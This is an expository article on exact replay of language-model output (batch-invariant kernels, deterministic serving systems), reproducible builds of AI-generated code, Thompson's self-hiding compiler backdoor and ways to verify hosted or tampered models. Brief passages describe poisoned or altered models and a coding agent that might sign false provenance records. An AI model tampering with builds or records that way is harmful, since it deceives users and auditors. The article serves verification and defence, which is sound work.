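A provider can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself. Chauvin and colleagues recount that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a faulty update for the third. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that after an unannounced change, compliance documents may describe a different model from the one customers get.

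Developers can rule out unannounced changes to a model by downloading it and running it themselves, but its output will still vary. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their own installation at temperature zero, and with one of the two agent programs the model's score ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent between runs.

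## Can the model be made to give the same output every time?

When a team runs its own model at temperature zero, the remaining variation usually comes from how computers round numbers when adding them.

### Why greedy decoding still varies

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1004 at each step and rounds it to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010. Real chips work in binary, but the effect is the same. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and gets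 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that language models generating text hardly ever need GPU cores to add their results to a shared total as each one finishes. Many people think this is why the order of addition varies, since the cores work at once and may finish in a different order on each run. But multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives the same bits every time.

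The order depends instead on the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together to save time. A *kernel* (a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, unrelated to the Linux kernel) divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for that size. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, give an example with two cores. If the batch contains one request, the kernel gives each core half of the sum and then adds the halves, like the pairs above. If it contains four requests, there is enough work to give each core whole sums, and each core adds from left to right.

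The server may well be deterministic if you count all the requests it receives as its input. But each user sends only one of those requests and can't know how many other people are using the server at that moment.

Output can also vary for reasons other than batching. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single prompt by itself on an Nvidia H100 and got different answers until they switched off one of Nvidia's own routines. At step 280, a token's score had changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead.

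Such flips are rare, because the best token usually leads by more than the rounding error. But after a flip, the model continues from different text, so everything that follows can change. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the researchers replaced the kernels with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

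In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs for 350 requests when a server handled them one at a time and when it batched them under load. The two outputs commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but most diverged almost immediately after the first difference. A long program is therefore more likely to change than a short answer, though short outputs can change too. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that ask a model to call a function, and in two of them the call changed with the shape of the batch. An agent could then have taken a different action because of other users' requests.

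### Kernels that ignore the rest of the batch

The repair in the Feynman experiment makes kernels *batch-invariant*, meaning that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. The hardest case is attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. If there are 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four parts of 250 because four cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed part size, such as 256 tokens, which gives three full parts and one of 232. The number of parts then depends only on the length of the text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in SGLang, one of the main open-source engines for running language models on servers.

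Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the load. When Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts with a small model, vLLM took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode reduced throughput by up to 74 percent on much larger models. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a training run was 2.4 times slower when text generation and training had to match bit for bit, though the developers had also switched off a compiler that normally speeds up the model.

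If one request in a batch needs deterministic output, every request in the batch slows down. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang produced 845 tokens per second when handling ten ordinary requests at once, and 931 with an eleventh. When the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the total fell to 415, because all eleven had to use the slower kernels.

Better kernels can recover some of the speed. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, describe two attention kernels used by the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. One gives each text to a single core, which works well when there are enough texts to occupy all the cores. The other spreads a text over several cores, which is faster when only a few texts are left. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing a single bit of the result. DeepSeek also uses batch-invariant kernels in training.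 Few teams could copy this easily, because they would have to write such kernels for each operation and each kind of hardware.

### Checking afterwards, or fixing the batch's shape

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, lets the server use its fast kernels and corrects the result afterwards. After every 64 tokens or so, the server recomputes those tokens in a block of fixed size, so the kernels always add in the same order. Suppose the fast kernels wrote `return sorted(customers)` and the recomputation gives `return sorted(records)`. The server keeps everything up to the bracket, adds `records` and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored for those tokens, because small errors in them could change a later token. Users see only tokens that have passed the check. Each check produces at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck.

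Only requests that require deterministic output need these checks. In the test with eleven requests, Gond and colleagues got 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang. Larger blocks make checking more efficient, but an early mismatch then wastes more work. The server recomputed about 7 percent of tokens with blocks of 32 tokens and 46 percent with blocks of 256. The waste also depends on the model. When Zhao and colleagues ran LLM-42 with blocks of 64, the server threw away 18 percent of its tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that rounding errors sometimes change which parts it uses.

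Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. Most fast kernels treat every position in a batch alike and change their order of addition only when the batch changes shape. CoRun therefore keeps the shape fixed by processing each prompt separately and then generating text in batches of 256 places, with dummy entries in the empty ones. Its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, requests have to wait while the server processes a long prompt ahead of them, and when there are few requests, the server uses most of its computation on dummy entries. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places.

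Their determinism test used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. The Feynman answers agreed for 102 tokens, so eight matching tokens would prove little. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which can reveal differences too small to change the text.

BlockLock protects only chosen requests in a batch. In its main version, each request gets a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size, so the protected request's row stays the same when the other requests change. Qi and colleagues compared repeated runs on single GPUs, changing the other requests in the batch. Ordinary batching gave the same text in 53 percent of pairs, while BlockLock did so in all of them. BlockLock was about 5 to 7 percent slower than ordinary vLLM across eight datasets, but padding can slow it much more, and added 43.5 percent to the time for one group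 of code-editing requests. BlockLock doesn't guarantee the same output if the batch size changes, and Qi and colleagues haven't tested it on mixture-of-experts models.

It's hard to tell which method is fastest when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, but Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The two studies used different baselines and loads, so a team would have to measure the options on its own traffic.

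### A definition for the whole server

The order of addition can change with other requests, and also when a server reads a long prompt in several chunks or reuses stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin and colleagues therefore define determinism by the server's output, regardless of how the server produces it.

Let W be the configuration, meaning the model's weights, the number formats, and everything about the software and hardware that can affect the results. Whenever the server produces a token y for a request, it also computes a list ℓ of scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the pair (ℓ, y) is one output record. For a run T of the server, view_r(T) is the list of records for request r in order, leaving out other people's requests and any time spent waiting. The server is deterministic if, for any two runs T₁ and T₂ with the same W, and any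 new requests r₁ and r₂ in those runs,

r₁.prompt = r₂.prompt and r₁.sampler₀ = r₂.sampler₀

implies

view_r₁(T₁) ≼ view_r₂(T₂) or view_r₂(T₂) ≼ view_r₁(T₁).

Here sampler₀ is the initial state of the routine that picks tokens, including its random seed, and ≼ means "is the same as, or the beginning of". If one run has produced 50 tokens of the customer program and another has produced 80, the first 50 tokens of both must match, and the scores used to pick them must match bit for bit.

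The definition doesn't require a temperature of zero. A computer's random numbers normally come from a formula that starts with a seed, so the same seed gives the same draws. The server only has to give each request its own sequence of random numbers, whatever the request's place in the batch. Both LLM-42 and CoRun support this. Rounding is therefore a bigger obstacle to exact replay than the random draw.

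### How well do the deterministic modes work?

Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode, each with two attention kernels, FlashAttention 3 and one written in the GPU language Triton. They varied the batch, the size of the prompt chunks and the reuse of stored results. They also compared scores from generating a text token by token with scores from reading the finished text in one pass. The table gives the number of comparisons in which all the scores matched to the last bit, with the total in brackets. Vosti is their own engine.

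| Engine and kernel | Llama 3.1 8B, all tests (784) | Gemma 3 4B, batch (296) | Gemma 3 4B, chunks (90) | Gemma 3 4B, generating or reading (384) | Gemma 3 4B, stored results (14) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM, Triton | 784 | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 784 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang, Triton | 402 | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
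| Vosti | 784 | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Three of the four production set-ups passed every test on Llama, but all four failed some tests of every kind on Gemma. This is partly because Gemma limits some of its attention to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses a length for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to apply that limit, and the result affects how it divides up the additions. One long request can therefore change the arithmetic for a short request in the same batch.

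These failures are less serious than they look. Scores can differ in the last bit without changing any token, and Qin and colleagues say that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also describes the mode as a beta and lists Llama 3.1, but not Gemma 3, among the models its developers have validated it on. Still, a team would have to test its own model with its own settings before relying on the mode to make its outputs repeatable.

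Vosti comes with tests and a two-part proof. The first part covers the engine, the program that schedules requests and manages stored results. It shows that every stored result equals what the server would have computed from scratch. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler therefore get the same scores and the same token, which leaves them in the same state for the next step. The second part shows that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order on a request's data, whether the request is alone or in a batch.

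The guarantee holds only if the components in the proof's *trusted base* are correct. These include the GPU, the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code, the tool that translates the kernels for the proof, and the connection between the two parts. The proof also assumes that certain numbers inside the attention calculation are never infinite or undefined, and nothing checks this while the server is running. Qin and colleagues support these assumptions with tests, and Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

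For now, Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, so it can't run many of the largest open models. It completed simulated agent sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both engines. Vosti has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 65,000.

### What an exact replay needs

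All of these guarantees hold only for a fixed configuration. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes to the type of hardware, the kernel versions, the number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. A team that wants to replay a run next year therefore has to preserve the configuration as well as the prompt.

| What must stay the same | On the team's own servers | With a hosted model |
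| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The team keeps a copy | The user picks a model name, and the provider decides what runs behind it and for how long |
| Engine, kernels, compiler and settings | The team records and keeps the versions | The provider decides |
| Type and number of GPUs | The team needs the same set-up again | The provider decides |
| Seed and sampling settings | The team records them | The user can set them on some services |
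| Prompt, including hidden instructions and earlier messages | The team records it | The user can record what they sent, but not what the provider added |
| Tool results, for agents | The team records every one | The user can record results from tools they run themselves |

Agents are harder to replay because each tool result becomes part of the prompt for the next step. If an agent tests the customer program twice, the output might include "passed in 0.31 seconds" the first time and "passed in 0.29 seconds" the second. The prompts then differ, so even Vosti could give different answers. To replay the run exactly, the team has to give the agent the recorded results instead of running the tools again.

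Users of hosted models can't control most of this, and the providers don't claim that they can. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs. OpenAI also returns a fingerprint that identifies the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings, so users can notice some changes. But Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that answers may vary even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer outputs generally vary more. Cohere warns that updates to its models may invalidate a seed. OpenAI may also be removing the seed setting. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

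Providers also retire hosted models. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its interface on November 30, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Even someone who had saved every prompt and tool result from a project with that model would have had two months to replay it.

### What replay is good for

Replay is most useful for debugging. If a generated program loses a customer record, a developer can reproduce the run that wrote the program and look for the step where it went wrong. Without replay, the next attempt might produce a program that works, and the developer would not learn why the first one failed. Replay also helps engineers who maintain the server, because some of their bugs appear only with particular batches of requests.

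Replay also helps with audits, because an auditor can rerun a recorded prompt and confirm that it produces the stored program. Users could check a provider's work in a similar way. Gond and colleagues list evaluations, safety audits and regression tests as tasks that need identical output, and argue that most other requests don't. If a team only wants to ship the same program again, storing the generated code is much cheaper than preserving the GPUs and software that produced it.

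When the model is a build step, exact replay would make each build regenerate the same source code, as long as nobody changes the prompt or configuration. That code could still be incorrect. A small edit to the prompt could also still change the whole program, because Qin and colleagues' definition covers only requests with identical prompts.

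## Do reproducible builds still connect source code to the shipped program?

Most people install programs that somebody else compiled. Even if the source code is public and harmless, an attacker who controls the machine that compiles it can add code to the binary that isn't in the source. Reproducible builds let other people check for this by compiling the same source again and comparing the two binaries.

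### How rebuilders check a package

The definition from Reproducible Builds, which the first section introduced, has three inputs: the source code s, the build environment e and the build instructions i. If B_r(s, e, i) is the artifact that comes out of run r, the condition is

B_r(s, e, i) = B_q(s, e, i)

for any two runs r and q, whoever carries them out.

The source is usually one revision from version control, and the instructions are the commands that build it. The environment is harder to specify. According to Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?*, it includes at least the build tools and their versions, and sometimes the folder, the user's name or the time zone. A newer compiler counts as a different environment, so the build can still be reproducible even though the newer compiler may produce different bytes. The developers decide which details of the environment matter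 and which artifacts have to match, and they usually don't require build logs to match.

A build fails the test when something undeclared gets into the artifact. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann's ten-year study of the Nix package collection found that dates are a common cause (summarized in Reproducible Builds, June 2026). Builds can also pick up random numbers or the contents of uninitialized memory. Developers look for these problems with tools such as disorderfs, which deliberately makes the file system behave unpredictably, and diffoscope, which shows where two artifacts differ.

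Suppose Debian, a Linux distribution, packages the customer program from the earlier sections. Debian's build machine compiles it and records the build environment in a .buildinfo file. A rebuilder, a separate machine that may belong to somebody else, recreates that environment, compiles the same source and compares its package's hash with Debian's. If the hashes match, the rebuilder can publish a signed statement confirming it. The tool repro-threshold lets users act on these statements. In a demonstration that Reproducible Builds describes, it queries two independent rebuilders about every package and blocks the installation of any that they haven't confirmed.

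In May 2026, Paul Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian now blocks new packages that fail the rebuild, and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, from entering "testing", the collection that will become its next stable release. Packages already in testing that have never reproduced can apparently stay. Gevers (2026) added in *Re: bits from the release team* that maintainers can ask for an exception by filing a bug report that explains why they can't fix the problem.

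The rule affects few packages, because most already pass. That month, It's FOSS reported that 98.29 percent of the packages that work on every type of processor were reproducible (23,731 passed and 414 failed). Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* gave rates above 98 percent for all processor types. A separate dashboard from Reproducible Builds shows a lower rate, 95.4 percent for ordinary PC processors, but Gevers calls that system a stress test. The rule uses the easier test, which tries to reproduce the files that Debian ships, and Gevers argues that this is what matters to users.

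### When a model wrote the code

If a model wrote the customer program once and the developer stored the code, none of this changes. The stored code is s, and a rebuilder can confirm that the binary came from it without the model or the prompt. The rebuilder probably can't tell that a model wrote the code.

A reproducible build can show that the shipped program was built from the stored source code. It can't confirm a developer's claim that the code came from a particular prompt, such as "sort customer records by surname". The same limit applies to code written by people, since rebuilding a program never verified which notes its author worked from.

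Sometimes people need to know where code came from. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) recounts a dispute about chardet, a Python library that detects a text file's character encoding. In March 2026 its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days. He released the new version under the permissive MIT license instead of the LGPL, which requires modified versions to keep its terms. An analysis found less than 1.3 percent structural overlap with earlier versions. The original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that Blanchard couldn't claim to have started afresh after working on the old code for a decade. A reproducible build could show that the new package matches its published code, but not what the agent drew on to write that code.

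Debian has decided not to record much about this step. In August 2026 its developers chose among eight policies on language models. The winning text, *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits the tools, holds all contributions to the same standards and expects contributors to review and test generated code. It encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. It beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. It also beat, by 203 to 148, a policy under which contributors "should" disclose substantial use. That policy grew out of *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, a February draft by Lucas Nussbaum (2026). The draft suggested labelling commits with a line such as "Generated-By", which would name the tool but not reveal the prompt.

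Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, points out that the people who review and rebuild Debian's packages still have only the code changes to go by. Checking that the code does what the developer wanted therefore still depends on human review, but reviewers may have much more code to read.

### When the model runs in every build

With the model as build step, the source is a prompt p, and run r of the model turns it into code M_r(p). The artifact is then

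B(M_r(p), e, i),

so two rebuilders will usually get different files even if the compiler is deterministic. If they drew from the 1,000 Feynman answers in the previous section, they would match less than 8 percent of the time. If honest rebuilders nearly always disagree, a mismatch no longer gives anybody a reason to suspect one of the machines. Debian's rule would keep such a package out of testing unless the maintainer got an exception.

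One remedy is to declare everything that affects the model's output as part of the build environment, so that rerunning the model gives exactly the same output. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called NYKevin objected that a seed gives the same output only with a specific program on specific hardware. Another reader, excors, replied that ordinary reproducible builds also need largely the same compiler, settings and type of processor. The definition of a reproducible build therefore already allows for such requirements.

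By the definition, excors is right. But the Reproducible Builds project also wants users to be able to install the build environment easily, ideally from free software on public websites, and to review and rebuild its tools. Nobody outside the provider can install a hosted model. A team can download an open-weights model, but reviewing its billions of numbers is a different task from reviewing a compiler's source code.

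Members of the Reproducible Builds project are unsure what the definition of reproducibility should include. *Collaborative Working Sessions* records a summit discussion about treating a build as a pure function, so that anything not declared as an input has no effect on the output. Participants agreed to stop treating "human verifiable" inputs as part of reproducibility and to make that a separate goal. By that definition, a build from a prompt and an exactly replayable model would count as reproducible even if nobody could work out why the prompt led to that code. Participants didn't agree on whether a build may use the network or fetch files from elsewhere. If it may not, a build that calls a hosted model would not count as reproducible, even if the model always returned the same output.

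Even a build that can be replayed today may not be replayable later. In its July report, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously reproduced. They built 83 percent of them, and 94 percent of those were still identical, so about 78 percent of the total could be reproduced again. Missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failed builds. A retired model would also be a missing dependency, and volunteers couldn't replace it if its weights were never public.

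The other remedy is to save the generated code and treat it as the source. The model's role is then to write source code again, and a reproducible build can connect that code to the shipped program as usual. AdamW, another reader in gf2p8affineqb's discussion, had seen several people experiment with calling a model for every output. As far as AdamW could tell, they all soon concluded that it was better to have the model write deterministic code once.

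### Is the prompt the source?

Saving the code solves the technical problem, but some people would say the saved file isn't really the source. Free-software licenses usually define source code as the preferred form of a program for making modifications. This definition prevents a company from publishing code that nobody can reasonably edit, such as the output of a generator, while withholding the file its own engineers work on.

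For generated code, the result of the test depends on how the developers make later changes. If they fix the customer program by editing its sorting routine, the code is the preferred form. If they only ever edit the prompt and regenerate the code, the prompt probably is. The GitHub developer from the first section, who rarely looked at the generated Go code, is close to the second case. In ordinary software, a rebuilder compiles the same file that people edit, but in this second case people edit the prompt and a rebuilder can start only from the generated code.

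Debian developers have argued about this since at least 2025. The *debian project 202504 summary* quotes a developer called Ansgar as holding that the preferred form of AI-assisted work is the output itself, especially if somebody edits it further. Dominik George objected that such output derives from copyrighted works and so cannot meet Debian's requirements for accurate copyright files and reproducible sources.

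A month later, Simon Josefsson took the opposite idea to its conclusion. He asked whether, if a package may depend on a language model to build, Debian could replace the source code of `sudo` with a prompt for a secure replacement. (`sudo` lets ordinary users run commands as the administrator, so a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine.) Josefsson meant this as a warning. He feared that models would become another way to bring proprietary content into Debian.

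Mahinovs (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, replied that replacing source code with a call to a generator would be silly, whatever data the model had learned from. He saw nothing wrong with developers using a model to write code that they then review, and compared this to using templates. He also noted that the Debian Free Software Guidelines, which set the conditions for calling software free, did not require bit-by-bit reproducibility. They may still not require it, but since May 2026 Gevers's rule would block the prompt version of `sudo`. Debian never settled the wider question of what its guidelines require of AI models, because the proposal to vote on it was withdrawn.

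A practical objection to treating the prompt as source is that there often isn't a single prompt. In the LWN discussion, excors described coding assistants as a mixture of several model sessions, outside tools and user replies, and argued that publishing all that input would be like distributing a picture as a list of Photoshop commands and brush strokes. Another reader, udorsch, answered that vector graphics work much this way, and work well. gf2p8affineqb replied that vector formats, unlike prompts, have formal definitions.

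Few developers would choose to maintain a program by editing an early message in an agent session, since everything after it might change. The code therefore seems to be the preferred form for making changes when it comes from an agent session. If somebody maintains a short specification and generates the code from it, the project has good reason to publish both, since people need the specification to change the program and the code to check the binary.

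### Should the model be reproducible too?

If a model is part of the build, a rebuilder might reasonably ask where the model came from. Hatta argues that copyleft, the legal device in licenses like the GPL that keeps modified versions free, always relied on users being technically able to derive the program they ran from the source they received. Models break this link because their weights depend on training code, data, settings, random numbers, software and hardware, and even publishing all of these would not ensure that others could produce the same weights.

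Hatta therefore wants to extend reproducible builds to the models themselves. The proposal has seven requirements and mainly targets future self-improving systems, but most of it applies to current models. Developers would list every training input exactly, make the training deterministic, and either name the hardware or supply software that removes its effects. Independent organizations would retrain the models, or at least rerun them, and publish hashes of the results. Two further requirements cover self-improving systems, which would have to log every change they make to themselves and keep the result reproducible. Hatta admits that nobody yet knows how to keep it reproducible.

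The last requirement is that all this be affordable, and the proposal gives up a lot to meet it. Hatta concedes that at 2026 prices it makes no sense to demand full reproducibility of a model with a trillion parameters, and suggests starting with small, specialized models and letting outsiders repeat only parts of the training. To the objection that such rules would favor large companies, Hatta replies that the obligations should grow with model size and that neutral bodies should do the checking. This may well work for small models, but a team building software with a frontier model would get little from it.

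Where training can't be reproduced exactly, Hatta would accept a "reproducibility budget", a permitted numerical difference with a statistical test for it. This may be enough to show that a company trained its model as described, but a rebuilder with a nearly identical model could still get a different binary, so it doesn't make the build reproducible.

Mahinovs's objection would still apply even if rebuilders had a perfect copy of the model. They could trace the binary back through the prompt and the weights to the training data, but the prompt for `sudo` would still not specify what a secure replacement has to do.

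### What should a project keep?

A project that uses generated code has roughly four options, and it can combine them.

| What the project keeps | What a third party can verify | What remains on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The generated code | The binary matches the code bit by bit | Which prompt, model or person produced the code |
| The prompt and a pinned model, with its seed and full configuration | The prompt leads to this code and this binary, if they can run the same set-up | Where the model's weights came from |
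| The code and a transcript of the session | The binary matches the code, and the code matches the end of the transcript | Whether the transcript is complete and genuine |
| Only the prompt and a set of tests, with new code in each build | Their own build passes the same tests | Whether the two builds agree on anything the tests don't cover |

Storing the generated code needs no new infrastructure. It also lets anyone read the code, which is more useful than knowing its origin if the aim is to find out what the program does. Pinning the model lets rebuilders check the origin too, but the weights and suitable hardware must stay available to every rebuilder for as long as anyone wants to check.

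A transcript may be easier to produce, but it doesn't give outsiders the same check. Colin Winter wrote on the Reproducible Builds mailing list that most record-keeping rules require organizations to keep logs, but don't require that an outsider be able to confirm that a log is unaltered and as old as its owner claims. Outsiders then have to trust the organization they are auditing. The same problem applies to transcripts. A signed and dated hash would show that nobody changed the transcript after it was signed, but the developer could have edited it before then.

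If the model is available and its outputs can be reproduced, an auditor can also feed it the recorded conversation up to some point and check that it produces the recorded next step. Checking only a sample of steps saves money but can miss isolated changes. If a developer forged one step out of 100, an auditor who replayed ten at random would miss it nine times out of ten.

The last option is to relax the comparison itself, which has a respectable precedent. *No Snake Oil*, a paper by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues that Reproducible Builds also summarized, studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of cases. The researchers then wrote a program that converts each package to a standard form and accepts two packages as equivalent if their standard forms are identical.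 Among rebuilds whose source code was equivalent to the original's, it accepted 60.2 and 78.9 percent for the two tools.

This works because both packages come from equivalent source code, so most of the differences are by-products of packaging. However, two runs of a model produce different source code. Converting both programs to a standard form might remove differences in names, such as `customers` and `records`, but it would rarely show that two different algorithms do the same job. The project would have to compare behavior with tests instead, and the two sorting programs that led to Ruth Okafor getting a second letter passed all the same tests. Whoever runs the build could also add a feature that no test exercises, and an honest rebuilder would find no mismatch.

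## How can users tell whether the generator or its output was tampered with?

When independent rebuilders get the same hash, they confirm that a binary came from its source, provided their compiler has not been corrupted. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted binary, and their hashes will still match.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how such a compiler could escape notice. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version of the binary compiles the source code of the next. Thompson's harmless example is `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab in C. To add it, the developers first write in the compiler's source that `\v` means character number 11. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the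 new binary already translates `\v` to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but each binary still compiles it into the next.

An attack can survive in the same way. Thompson planted code in the C compiler that recognized the Unix `login` program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password known to the attacker. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have become suspicious, so he added a second piece of code that recognizes the compiler itself and reinserts both pieces whenever somebody compiles it. After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete both pieces from the source. People can then read every line of the source for `login` and the compiler without finding anything wrong.

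Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects users from untrusted code. The same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a defence that uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect compiler binary, s its published source, and T another compiler that the tester has reason to trust. Let c(s, A) be the binary that A produces from s. In the simplest case, where the vendor built A with an earlier binary of the same source, the test has four steps.

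1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the tester has the right source and settings. A corrupted compiler also passes, because it reinserts its attack.
2. Compile s with T to get a new compiler, X = c(s, T). It will have different bytes from A, because T generates different machine instructions.
3. Compile s again, this time with X, to get Y = c(s, X).
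4. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, A and X are binaries of the same program, so they give the same output for the same input and Y = c(s, X) = c(s, A) = A. If A contains Thompson's attack, X still doesn't, because T did not insert it. Y is then clean and differs from A.

The test requires the compiler that s describes to be deterministic. If that compiler picked registers at random, Y and A would differ even without tampering. T must also implement the language semantics that s relies on, and neither T nor the machine running the test may contain an attack that affects these compilations. T and A don't have to produce the same machine code, and they rarely would.

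Even then, a mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since a bug in T or a forgotten setting could also cause it. But the possible causes are few enough for an engineer to track down. A match shows only that A corresponds to s. If s itself contains a backdoor, the test will still pass, so somebody still has to read the source.

### Why the test doesn't work for a language model

A language model has no counterpart to source code, because its training code describes how to adjust the weights but not what the finished model will write. Hatta notes that users who have only the weights, the training code or the data can't check whether the disclosed training produced those weights. They also can't tell whether somebody slipped harmful material into the training data. Retraining the model may not settle the matter, because even an honest developer may not get the same weights twice.

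The comparison in step 4 would fail too. An untampered model often generates different code each time it is given the same prompt, although the deterministic serving methods described earlier can prevent that. Using a second model wouldn't help. While two C compilers have to preserve the same meaning of a C program, two language models can interpret "sort customer records by surname" differently, so their programs would almost certainly differ even if neither model had been tampered with.

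In one respect, though, a corrupted model is easier to catch than Thompson's compiler. The model writes source code, so reviewers can see the flaw if a developer stores the code. If the model runs in every build and nobody keeps or reads the code, the flaw is nearly as hard to find as one inserted by Thompson's compiler.

### Records and signatures

Without an equivalent test, users can ask for evidence of where an artifact came from. A *provenance record* is metadata, usually signed, that lists the inputs, tools and machine used to produce the artifact. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework sets requirements for such records. SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November of that year. This version added a track for threats in writing, reviewing and managing source code.

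The levels for builds, according to SLSA's *Build* guide, run from 0 to 3:

| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong revision |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

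At level 1, anyone can forge the record. At level 2, a customer who checks the signature can detect that somebody replaced the package on the download server. Level 3 would be particularly useful if a coding agent runs inside the build, because the agent couldn't get the key it would need to sign a false record.

If a build generates the customer program from a prompt, its record could list the prompt, the model's name and the machine. But if the model is hosted, the build platform can record only the model name it requested, not which weights the provider used.

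Developers can also sign a hash of a model's weights file, so that anyone who downloads a copy can check that nobody has altered it. The signature doesn't show how the developers trained the model, and it doesn't help customers of a hosted model, who never receive the file.

### Checking a provider token by token

Customers of hosted models have practical reasons to want a way to check what they are being served. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies hosting the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. The model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious syntax errors in code.

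Their method, Token-DiFR, needs a trusted copy of the model and the random seed that the provider used. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into this copy in a single pass and gets the scores for every position. Many servers draw a token by adding seeded random noise to the scores and taking the highest total. If ℓ_i is the score of token i, g_i is its noise and T is the temperature, the verifier can compute how far the provider's token c fell short of the winner:

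δ = max_i (ℓ_i + T·g_i) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c).

Suppose the verifier's total is 5.10 for `customers` and 5.09 for `records`, and the provider's program contains `records`. Then δ is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider's token had a total of 1.10, δ would be 4, and rounding would be an unlikely explanation. The verifier caps extreme values of δ, averages δ over many tokens, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold based on honest runs.

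Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest runs. The match rate can be this high even though answers drift apart after one different token, because the verifier always continues from the provider's text. One changed token therefore counts as only one mismatch.

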